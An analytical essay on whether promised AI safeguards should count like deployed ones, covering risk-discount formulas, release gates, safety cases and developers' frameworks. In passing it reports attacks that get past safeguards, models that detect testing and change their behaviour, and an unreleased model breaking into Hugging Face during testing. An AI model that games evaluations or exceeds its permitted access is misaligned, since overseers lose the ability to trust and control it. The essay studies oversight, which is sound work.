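# Should promised AI safeguards count the same as safeguards already in place?

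## What a promised safeguard is, and where the question arises

AI developers use safeguards to try to limit the harm their models can do. These include misuse filters, monitoring, limits on access and protection of model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model). Some safeguards are already running, but others have only been promised, and regulators, courts, investors and the public have to decide how much those promises should count.

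In an invented case, a company releases a model in January that can provide a good deal of information about dangerous pathogens. The same day, it promises to add a misuse filter by July. The filter is software that screens users' questions and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. In March, the company truthfully tells a customer that it has "a plan for biological misuse".

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. In March, however, the planned filter is not yet screening any requests.

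### The stages of a safeguard

A safeguard can go through seven stages. Here they are for the filter.

| Stage | The filter at that stage | Does it block anything on the released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company tells reporters that it is working on a filter | No |
| Promised | The company undertakes, in public or in a contract, to have the filter running by July | No |
| Designed | Engineers settle which requests the filter should catch and how many it may miss | No |
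| Built | The software exists and runs on the company's test machines | No |
| Deployed | The filter screens real traffic to the released model | Yes, to an unknown degree |
| Verified | Testers have attacked the filter and found that it meets a stated standard | Yes, to a measured degree |
| Maintained | The company keeps the filter on and repairs it as attackers learn | Yes, for as long as the work goes on |

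The order can vary. A company may build a safeguard before announcing it, or promise one that nobody yet knows how to design. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described making a model reliably refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones as an open problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that attacks on safeguards succeeded fairly often, although less often than before. So "July" might be the delivery date for routine engineering work or a guess about when research will succeed, and the company's announcement could read the same either way.

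The difference between a built safeguard and a deployed one is easy to overlook. A safeguard counts as deployed only where it operates on the system whose risk it should reduce. Suppose the filter guards the company's own chat website but not the interface through which other businesses send requests to the model. Then it is not deployed for those businesses' users, even though it has been built.

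Verifying a safeguard requires people who try to make it fail. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the usual method, red-teaming, in which a dedicated team (perhaps from outside the company) looks for ways to make the model behave dangerously and certifies the safeguard only if it finds none. Auditors use the related term "operating effectiveness" for whether a control worked over a period, as distinct from whether it was well designed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that the leaders of six AI companies signed in September 2026, also separates having a control from checking it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check that they operate as intended, an outside auditor to assess them again, and a board committee to receive the reports.

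Even a good test result can become outdated. If the filter passes in August, the company knows only how it performed against attacks people had thought of by then. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch each weakness and attackers look for the next, and they cite one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other contributors. The filter also uses computing power on every request, so someone inside the company will always have a reason to scale it back.

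A customer who relies in December on the August test is therefore trusting the company's future conduct, as the reader of the January announcement was. The customer has much less to take on trust, because the company has shown that it can build the filter, and the protection now lapses only if somebody removes or neglects it. But outsiders may not hear about a change of plan. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' published safety documents and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient one. Zhu counted changes to documents, and a deleted sentence does not prove that anyone switched a safeguard off. Still, a company can weaken its written commitment to maintain the filter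 without the customer noticing.

### Frameworks, thresholds and gates

Developers usually make such promises in a safety framework, a published document describing how the company will assess severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. METR, a research group that helped originate the idea of these frameworks, counted twelve companies with one in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

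The practice grew out of voluntary pledges. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to disclose their safety procedures and share information about attempts to get around safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks and, in the words of the UK government, to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

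Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company owes stronger protection. For the invented model, the threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, since the test would involve making the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists substitutes, from laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in down to sets of biology questions. The less expensive tests are easier than the real task, so a model will tend to pass them before it has the dangerous ability, and a developer can use that margin as a buffer. Developers may also have to act without a clear answer. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

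An if-then commitment is a promise to have a safeguard in place once a threshold is reached. In the Carnegie Endowment version, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. These commitments appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, because they can still agree on what should happen when one does. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the protections soon too, and those who doubt it will ever arrive are agreeing to little more than testing.

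This also explains why AI developers so often promise safeguards they have not built, and why many of these promises are legitimate. A developer whose models are nowhere near the threshold does not need the filter yet, and its promise is a plan for what to do if they reach it.

An if-then commitment may not specify whether safeguards must be in place before a model is released. Bengio and colleagues give a typical example in which the developer "will implement" stronger security, deployment controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices with weapons. With that wording, a company could release its model in January, add the safeguards in July and claim it had kept its promise. Under the Carnegie version, however, a developer that cannot yet put the safeguards in place should not deploy the model, or even store it.

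A rule with that effect, called a release gate, bars a developer from training a model further, using it or releasing it until a stated safeguard is operating. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Under a release gate, the company in the example would have had to choose in January between finishing the filter and waiting.

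Companies sometimes hold back models for safety reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two months earlier OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's safety requirements (Israel National News, *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*). In both cases the company that held back the release can also decide to go ahead with it.

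A developer decides whether a gate may open by estimating residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards actually in place. Frameworks commonly call for a test of the model's abilities before any safeguards are added, then a residual-risk analysis or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In March, the July filter does not reduce the invented model's residual risk. Any protection at that point comes from other measures, such as training the model to refuse.

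### Binding force and present risk

Whether the law holds the company to its July date is a separate question from whether the promise makes anyone safer in March, though people often treat them as one. The answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Suppose the company has signed a contract with a large customer and will owe heavy damages if the filter is late. This is a binding commitment, meaning one that a court or regulator can enforce, but someone who seeks help with a pathogen in March still uses the same unfiltered model. Now suppose a rival switched on a filter in January without promising anyone anything. That filter has blocked requests since the first day, but the rival may remove it tomorrow without breaking any obligation.

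Suppose attempts at misuse arrive evenly through the year and the filter stops nine in ten. It would stop 90% of the year's attempts if it ran from January, but only 45% if it started in July as promised. Making the promise legally binding can raise the chance that the filter starts in July, but it cannot stop the attempts made before then. Some exposure can also continue after July. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that anyone holding a model's weights may be able to undo its refusal training and other controls, so if a thief copies the weights in April, the July filter will never screen that copy.

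The promise can still change what the company does before the filter exists. The same primer quotes Anthropic as having found that several teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. Such hiring makes a working filter in July more likely, but it doesn't protect the user in March.

President Trump called the White House AI accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that, in practice, this means companies face political and reputational pressure but no penalty if they fall short. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the controls, and that the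 word "will" appears only where they agree to hold regular meetings.

The same writer offers a better standard, drawn from the law on agreements the committee negotiates with private companies. These agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A promise can be effective without being enforceable, or the reverse. The accord is not enforceable, but testers would have to determine whether the signatories' existing safeguards are effective, whatever verbs the accord uses.

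### Four decisions

How much credit the July filter deserves also depends on who is asking. Four decisions require an answer.

One decision is whether to release the model. The developer's own managers usually make it, and they need to know the risk from the first day onwards. The Seoul pledge, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), tells companies to consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations". On that wording, an unbuilt filter doesn't count in January. But the pledge allows a company to go ahead if it judges that residual risks "would stay below the thresholds", and a manager with a launch date might interpret "would" as allowing the July filter to count.

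A regulator, by contrast, has to decide whether the company is complying with the law. California law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Compliance therefore depends heavily on what the company chose to write. If its framework required the filter before release, the company broke it in January. If the framework scheduled the filter for July, the company may be complying all spring while nothing screens the model, and it would deserve full credit for compliance but none for protection.

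Then, in April, a user obtains help from the model, people fall ill, and a court or an insurer has to work out who pays. The promise could count for the company, as evidence that it took the danger seriously, or against it, as evidence that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. American policy on liability is still forming. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, published by the law firm Baker Botts in October 2026, describes a new federal task force whose job includes considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

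Finally, investors, customers and researchers compare developers to decide which to trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 50% for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, because it listed possible measures without an explicit commitment to implement them. That mark is sensible for a document, but a scorer who looks only at documents could rank the company with the firmly worded July promise above a rival that already runs a filter but wrote in its framework only that it "may" use one.

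## The arguments for and against giving promises equal credit

If the filter promised for July arrives on time and stops nine attempts in ten, it prevents 45% of the year's misuse. But companies miss dates, and some never deliver, so a fair value for the promise has to account for that risk, how well the filter will work, and how much harm people can do before it arrives.

### A discount for promises

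A simple formula covers all of this:

risk removed = effectiveness × chance of delivery × share of the year's risk that comes after delivery

Suppose a company promises a filter that would remove 80% of the risk while it runs. The company has a 70% chance of delivering it halfway through the year, and the risk is spread evenly over the year. The promise then reduces the year's expected risk by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%. The same filter running from the first day would reduce it by 80%, so the promise is worth about a third as much.

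The answer depends heavily on when the danger begins. If the model can't help anyone with pathogens until an upgrade in month six, all of the year's risk comes after the delivery date, and the promise removes 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 56% of it.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Share of the year's risk removed | Value compared with a filter running from day one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter runs from day one | 80% | 100% |
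| Filter promised for month six, danger present all year | 28% | 35% |
| Filter promised for month six, danger begins in month three | 37% | 47% |
| Filter promised for month six, danger begins in month six | 56% | 70% |

If the promised filter would work as well as the running one, effectiveness cancels out of the last column, and a reader can calculate the discount without knowing how well the filter will work. This assumption favors the promise, because nobody has tested the promised filter yet.

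A release gate lowers the expected risk by keeping the model off the market, where nobody can misuse it, until the filter is ready. The public faces half a year of filtered use if the filter arrives in month six, and no use if it never arrives. With a 70% chance that the filter arrives and 20% of the risk remaining once it does, the expected risk is 7% of what the unfiltered model would cause in a year (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2). That is less than the 20% that remains when the filter runs from January, but only because the model is unavailable for at least six months. During that time, the company loses revenue and its customers lose any benefits the model would have provided.

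With a gate, the main doubt is whether the company will stick to it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it loses patience and releases the model in January with only the promise. The expected risk rises to 20% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 72%), the same as if the filter had been running all year. So a fairly reliable gate can make a promise as good as a deployed safeguard, though it delays the release. Without a gate, equal credit is about right only if delivery is nearly certain and the danger has not yet begun.

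### The case for credit

Some safeguards address dangers that do not exist yet, and it would be odd to mark a company down for not running them today. The formula supports this argument, since the time discount disappears and only the doubt about delivery remains. But the company has to forecast correctly when the danger will arise. If the capability appears in month three, the value of the promise falls from 56% to 37%. An if-then commitment deals with this by tying the safeguard to the capability rather than a date, provided the company tests often enough to notice when the capability appears.

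Safeguard designs also improve with time. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that very specific advance commitments may be wrong for more capable systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. A company that commits to a design too early may be stuck with a bad one.

The prospect of a better safeguard later is a weaker reason for giving promises credit than it looks. Suppose a company could run a filter today that removes 60% of the risk, or wait for one that removes 80% but has only a 70% chance of being ready in month six, and otherwise won't arrive that year. If the danger is already present, waiting removes an expected 28% of the year's risk, while acting now removes 60%. Running the weaker filter now and replacing it in month six if the better one is ready removes an expected 67%. Waiting makes sense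 mainly where the danger lies ahead, or where building the early version would occupy the staff needed for the later one.

Promising a design also differs from promising the resources to find one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. Safety knowledge gained early protected against more of the hazard still to come. Fixing the division before anyone knew how well safety research would work made outcomes only slightly worse in the cases Gan tested, unless the safety work also made the models more capable. These results come from a hypothetical scenario, but they suggest that a developer unsure of the right filter can still commit computing power to safety research now.

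The argument that probably matters most to policymakers is that companies may stop making promises if they get no credit for them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) presents a game-theory model in which competitors in an AI race can agree beforehand to act safely. Only those who agree risk punishment if they then cut corners. Under rules like these, a company unsure whether it can deliver does best to promise nothing, and regulators would lose early notice of what companies plan. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the safety frameworks that some developers call responsible scaling policies, adds that such policies should help bring about effective regulation.

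This is a good argument for giving promises some credit, though a promise that removes 28% of the risk would deserve some anyway. It doesn't justify raising the credit from 28% to 80%.

### The case against

Full credit for a promised safeguard can remove a company's reason to build it. Suppose that being treated as safe is worth $20 million to the company, through lighter regulation and customers' trust, and that the filter costs $10 million. If the company gets full credit when it announces the filter in January, it gains nothing more by building it. If it gets 35% of the credit in January and the rest on delivery in July, building the filter brings in another $13 million, which is more than the filter costs.

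The estimated 70% chance of delivery assumed that the company still had something to gain by delivering. Giving full credit for the promise weakens that motive, so it can make the estimate too high. If the chance falls to 20%, the promise removes only 8% of the year's risk. The chance probably wouldn't fall to zero, since companies also fear accidents and lawsuits, and many of their employees care about safety. Giving all the credit on delivery would give the company the strongest reason to build the safeguard, but little reason to announce a plan that outsiders could hold it to.

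A company can also make its promises easier to keep by promising less. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* objects that these policies allow "overselling while underdelivering". Suppose the company instead promises a simple keyword filter, which removes 40% of the risk and has a 95% chance of arriving on time. Its record of keeping promises would improve, but the promise would remove only 19% of the risk. Vague promises cause a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers put off defining their safeguards until the dangerous capability emerges, so outsiders have no effectiveness figure to put into the formula.

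Another argument against equal credit is that competition can make promises hard to keep. A promise is easy to make while the danger is distant, but keeping it may later mean holding back a finished product while rivals sell theirs. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how a company that spends more on safety releases later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. Some frameworks openly allow for this pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an Anthropic provision under which the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

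One company's chance of delivery depends on what the others do. Suppose it is 85% if rivals keep their promises and 40% if they don't, with a two-in-three chance that they do. The average is still 70%. But when rivals break their promises, the company's promise removes only 16% of the risk, and the rivals' safeguards are missing too. Anyone who adds up several companies' promises as if they were independent will underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

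Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people often exaggerate how hopeless such races are. In his example, two countries are deciding whether to rush towards superintelligent AI. From one country's point of view, the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each has a reason to rush if the other is rushing. But if the other holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so holding back may be the better choice even for a selfish country. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation can last if each side expects it from the other.

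In that case, if everyone treats safety promises as worthless, companies will expect their rivals to break them and have more reason to break their own. That is a good reason to give promises some credit. But Carlsmith accepts that a company which doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do, and one such company could be enough to put pressure on the rest.

### A prediction from 2024

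In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient," a forecast Gallagher revisits in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Without accusing anyone of bad faith, they argued that only developers who satisfy investors and suppliers of computing power can afford to keep training leading models, and that those backers won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. They concluded that even a company founded for safety would end up acting like any other.

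Some readers thought this was too strong. They replied that a company that drops a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff, customers and regulators, and that investors may claim it misled them. They also argued that large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them, and pointed to costly voluntary promises in other industries, such as Apple's plan for a carbon-neutral supply chain. If critics dismiss every promise as meaningless, they added, companies have little reason to make better ones. Despite this disagreement, both sides wanted binding law.

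In February 2026 Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors who were "blazing ahead", and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, described the pressure it had created inside the company. Gallagher treats this as the prediction coming true, and that seems right on the main point, because the company gave up the promise that could have hurt it the most, for the reason Hermle and Leicht gave.

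The word "easily" is more doubtful. The first version of the policy dated from September 2023, so it lasted more than two years in a very competitive market. In November 2026, after dropping the pause commitment, the company delayed the general release of some frontier models, as Business Today reported. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors rule out all costly restraint. One case can't settle whether the right chance of delivery is 70% or 30%, but it does show why a company's record of keeping promises that required little sacrifice is poor evidence of whether it will keep one that requires a lot.

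### What makes a promise credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other people believe that whoever made it will follow through. That belief can be wrong, and safety depends on whether something actually makes the promised safeguard more likely to be delivered.

The cost of breaking a promise can give a company a reason to keep it. A company that cares only about money will keep its word if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what it would save by breaking the promise. If skipping a promised filter saves $50 million and the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to be above $100 million. Gallagher points out that California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every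 half hour. Damage to its reputation may cost it far more than the fine.

Who punishes a broken promise also matters. In the 2021 game-theory model, a competitor who punishes a promise-breaker slows its own progress in the race. An outside institution doesn't have this problem because it isn't racing.

Penalties do little if nobody can see the breach. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three. The regulator reviews devices before sale, keeps a database of reported harms and can withdraw permission to sell. AI developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements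 Rost examined.

Some AI promises are easier to check than others. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, but have more trouble telling whether a lab is using it for safety research or to make its models more capable. Outsiders can therefore only partly check a promise to spend 20% of computing power on safety. Tests of a finished safeguard can also be unreliable, because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

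The promiser can also give up control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI against them. It compares costly signals with "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the commitment difficult or impossible. For the company with the July filter, a costly signal might be a large deposit that it forfeits if the filter is late. The company could go further and give an outside body the power to block the release, so that its managers couldn't break the promise alone.

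Carlsmith favours something close to that veto for the most dangerous systems: a law that would bar developers from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear safety standards. Thomas would have the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do. Either arrangement would also bind competitors, so keeping the promise would put a company at less of a disadvantage. Gallagher warns that an auditor who checks a company against weak rules it wrote itself will probably find that it complied.

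If the company gives up control by binding itself to one filter design, it will need somebody's permission to switch when a better one appears in May. Letting an outside body approve a replacement, but only after seeing evidence that it protects at least as well, would avoid most of that problem.

### How a plan can enter a safety case

A manager who wants to release the model in January could write a safety case that mentions the July filter. Whether that is honest depends on where the filter appears in the argument.

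A safety case concerns a particular system in particular conditions. Buhl and colleagues say that it should specify the system, including its safeguards and who will have access to it, and that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. If the developer lists an unbuilt filter among the safeguards, the case describes a different system from the one being assessed. Buhl and colleagues do accept documented plans as evidence, alongside tests and expert judgement. But if a developer plans in March to add a filter in July, the plan is some evidence that the filter will exist in July and no evidence that the model is safe in March.

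*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include a promise properly. Its hypothetical developer has working safeguards but knows that attackers will find new ways around them, so it promises to bring risk back down within one month of noticing that it is rising towards the limit. The promise is a separate claim in the safety case, where a reviewer can challenge it. The developer must also estimate how high the risk could rise during that month, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and show that it would stay below the limit.

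Suppose the limit is 100 units of risk, the current level is 40, and the level could rise by as much as 50 each month. A promise to fix problems within one month is good enough, because the risk would reach at most 90. A promise to fix them within two months isn't, because the risk could reach 140.

The same test would require the developer to show that the risk stays below the limit for the six months before the July filter arrives, with no filter in place. If it can show that, it doesn't need the filter to justify a January release, and if it can't, even a sincere promise doesn't help. The developer can still write an honest case with an expiry date, arguing that today's model is too weak to be dangerous and that the case lapses before the expected upgrade. Or it can write the case for the filtered system and release nothing until that system exists.

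Even a case for a deployed safeguard contains a promise. Clymer and colleagues include in theirs the claim that the developer will keep its safeguards in place and effective as long as the model is in use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Engineers in older safety-critical industries start the safety case when they start the design and revise the case until they retire the system. They log each hazard, the actions assigned to deal with it, and the residual risk that somebody has decided to accept. The July filter would appear in such a log as an unfinished action, and somebody would have to accept the risk until the filter was in place. Plans therefore have a larger role than they would in a case written only for release day, but they still don't count as protection.

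Assessing present risk separately from future plans makes it harder to pass off a planned safeguard as one already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, now has one section for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and another for "Risk Reports". But neither this separation nor a safety case guarantees honesty. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

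## What developers' own frameworks require to be built, and when

Under some developers' frameworks, the company with the July filter would have had to hold its model back in January. Under others, it might have released the model and reported later on the filter's progress. The outcome depends on whether the framework's wording requires a safeguard to be planned, specified, implemented or tested, and whether that must happen before training, before employees use the model or before the public does.

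Texts that governments helped to write differ in how clearly they call for safeguards to be in place already. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes good practice as naming safeguards for each risk threshold in advance, and being ready to pause development or deployment if they "are not in place". In the Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". An unbuilt filter is reason enough to pause under the UK wording, but under the Seoul wording a company could argue that it may proceed because it can apply a filter and will do so later.

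### Before release or during development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels: High, for models that make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical, for models that could create unprecedented ones. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed and during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI never intends to release the Critical model.

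The safeguards a High model needs also depend on the danger. If the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before outsiders get access, so the invented company would need a working filter, or another safeguard that provided the same protection, in January. If the model can automate serious hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before the company uses it internally on a large scale. For a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the only requirement listed at the High level is security against theft and tampering.

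OpenAI's staff compile information on "the planned safeguards" into a Safeguards Report, which goes to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. But when the group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, it is supposed to look at "the safeguards in place and their effectiveness". So the report can include a filter planned for July, but the filter shouldn't count towards a January release. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

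OpenAI's framework sets firm timing for safeguards but no clear standard for how well the filter has to work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that OpenAI did not state what level of assurance it would demand, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has merit, because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a filter that stops six attacks in ten could pass or fail that test depending on who applies it.

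The timing is also less clear at the Critical level. In the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A specified safeguard is only at the design stage. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that adequately reduce the risk during development, which a design can't do. The natural reading of the two passages together is that OpenAI must stop until it knows what protection a Critical model needs, and may then continue only with that protection running. But someone who quoted only the table could argue that development may continue once the safeguards are designed.

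OpenAI also allows itself to reduce its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. This exception affects how strong a safeguard must be, but it doesn't let OpenAI substitute a promise for a safeguard that must be running.

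Since 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework has required a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels, and a governance body inside the company has to find that case adequate before general release. Meta describes the finished state of its safeguards more explicitly, referring to measures that it has "defined, implemented, and validated". An untested filter would not meet that description even if it were already screening real traffic.

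### The rewrite OpenAI announced

When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

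OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before publishing its revised framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. The company released the model two days later, and the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) still cited the Preparedness Framework as the basis for the classification. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026.

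OpenAI broke no promise, because it had said only that it expected to make the update. But without the update, the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard for outsiders to hold the company to. While it prepared Astra, OpenAI continued some training and testing under stricter security and kept a significant number of other workloads paused. That might be just what the framework required, but outsiders can't confirm it because they have no Critical standard to check it against.

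The planned rewrite also responds to a problem with timing. In July, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A misuse filter that only has to be ready by release day does not protect against damage the model causes before then.

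OpenAI has since moved several requirements earlier. For models at least as capable as an earlier one called Sol, it now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and during tests in which the model has access to tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is substantial for a safeguard on models it isn't yet selling.

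In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system. A model starts in a sealed research environment, may then go to employees for practical work, and may finally go to customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next one. This is closer to a series of release gates than anything in the 2025 framework. At the end of the month, OpenAI's leaders proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers in general should have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before they pass capability thresholds.

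OpenAI's practice seems to be ahead of its formal rules, whereas the usual worry about promised safeguards is that practice will fall behind. Someone who read only the framework would give the company too little credit for the monitoring it reports running today. But a company can abandon a practice it has described in a blog post without amending its framework. OpenAI (2026) also called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document on legal requirements in May.

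### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic began with the strictest timing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarized it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had "implemented" measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that wording, only safeguards already in place counted, and a missing one could stop training as well as release.

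The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stronger protection at each higher level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", as Anthropic (2026) later put it, because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need. That uncertainty was reasonable in 2023, but it meant nobody could have said whether a given set of safeguards met Anthropic's promise to implement the ASL-4 safeguards before it needed them.

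Anthropic at first partly addressed this problem by committing to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 on the grounds that it added needless complexity, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The changelog shows that Anthropic also loosened other requirements. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the result they had to achieve.

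Some of those revisions probably improved the policy. For example, Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. This puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, as a cautious regulator would want. The policy also still required safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming for general release at ASL-3, so they had to be verified as well as deployed.

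A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first turned on ASL-3 protection and had to meet that standard.

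Anthropic did build the safeguards. It says the policy pushed it to develop filters that screen both questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the whole ASL-3 package proved feasible at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account of its motives, but the filters exist, and the promise came before them. This is some evidence that a promise can lead to a working safeguard when a release depends on keeping it, at least if the safeguard is affordable.

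The promise was always somewhat less absolute than its summary. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the policy's early versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. With so many companies competing by then, this could realistically happen.

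### Plans, recommendations and goals

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July, without changing the basic design. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

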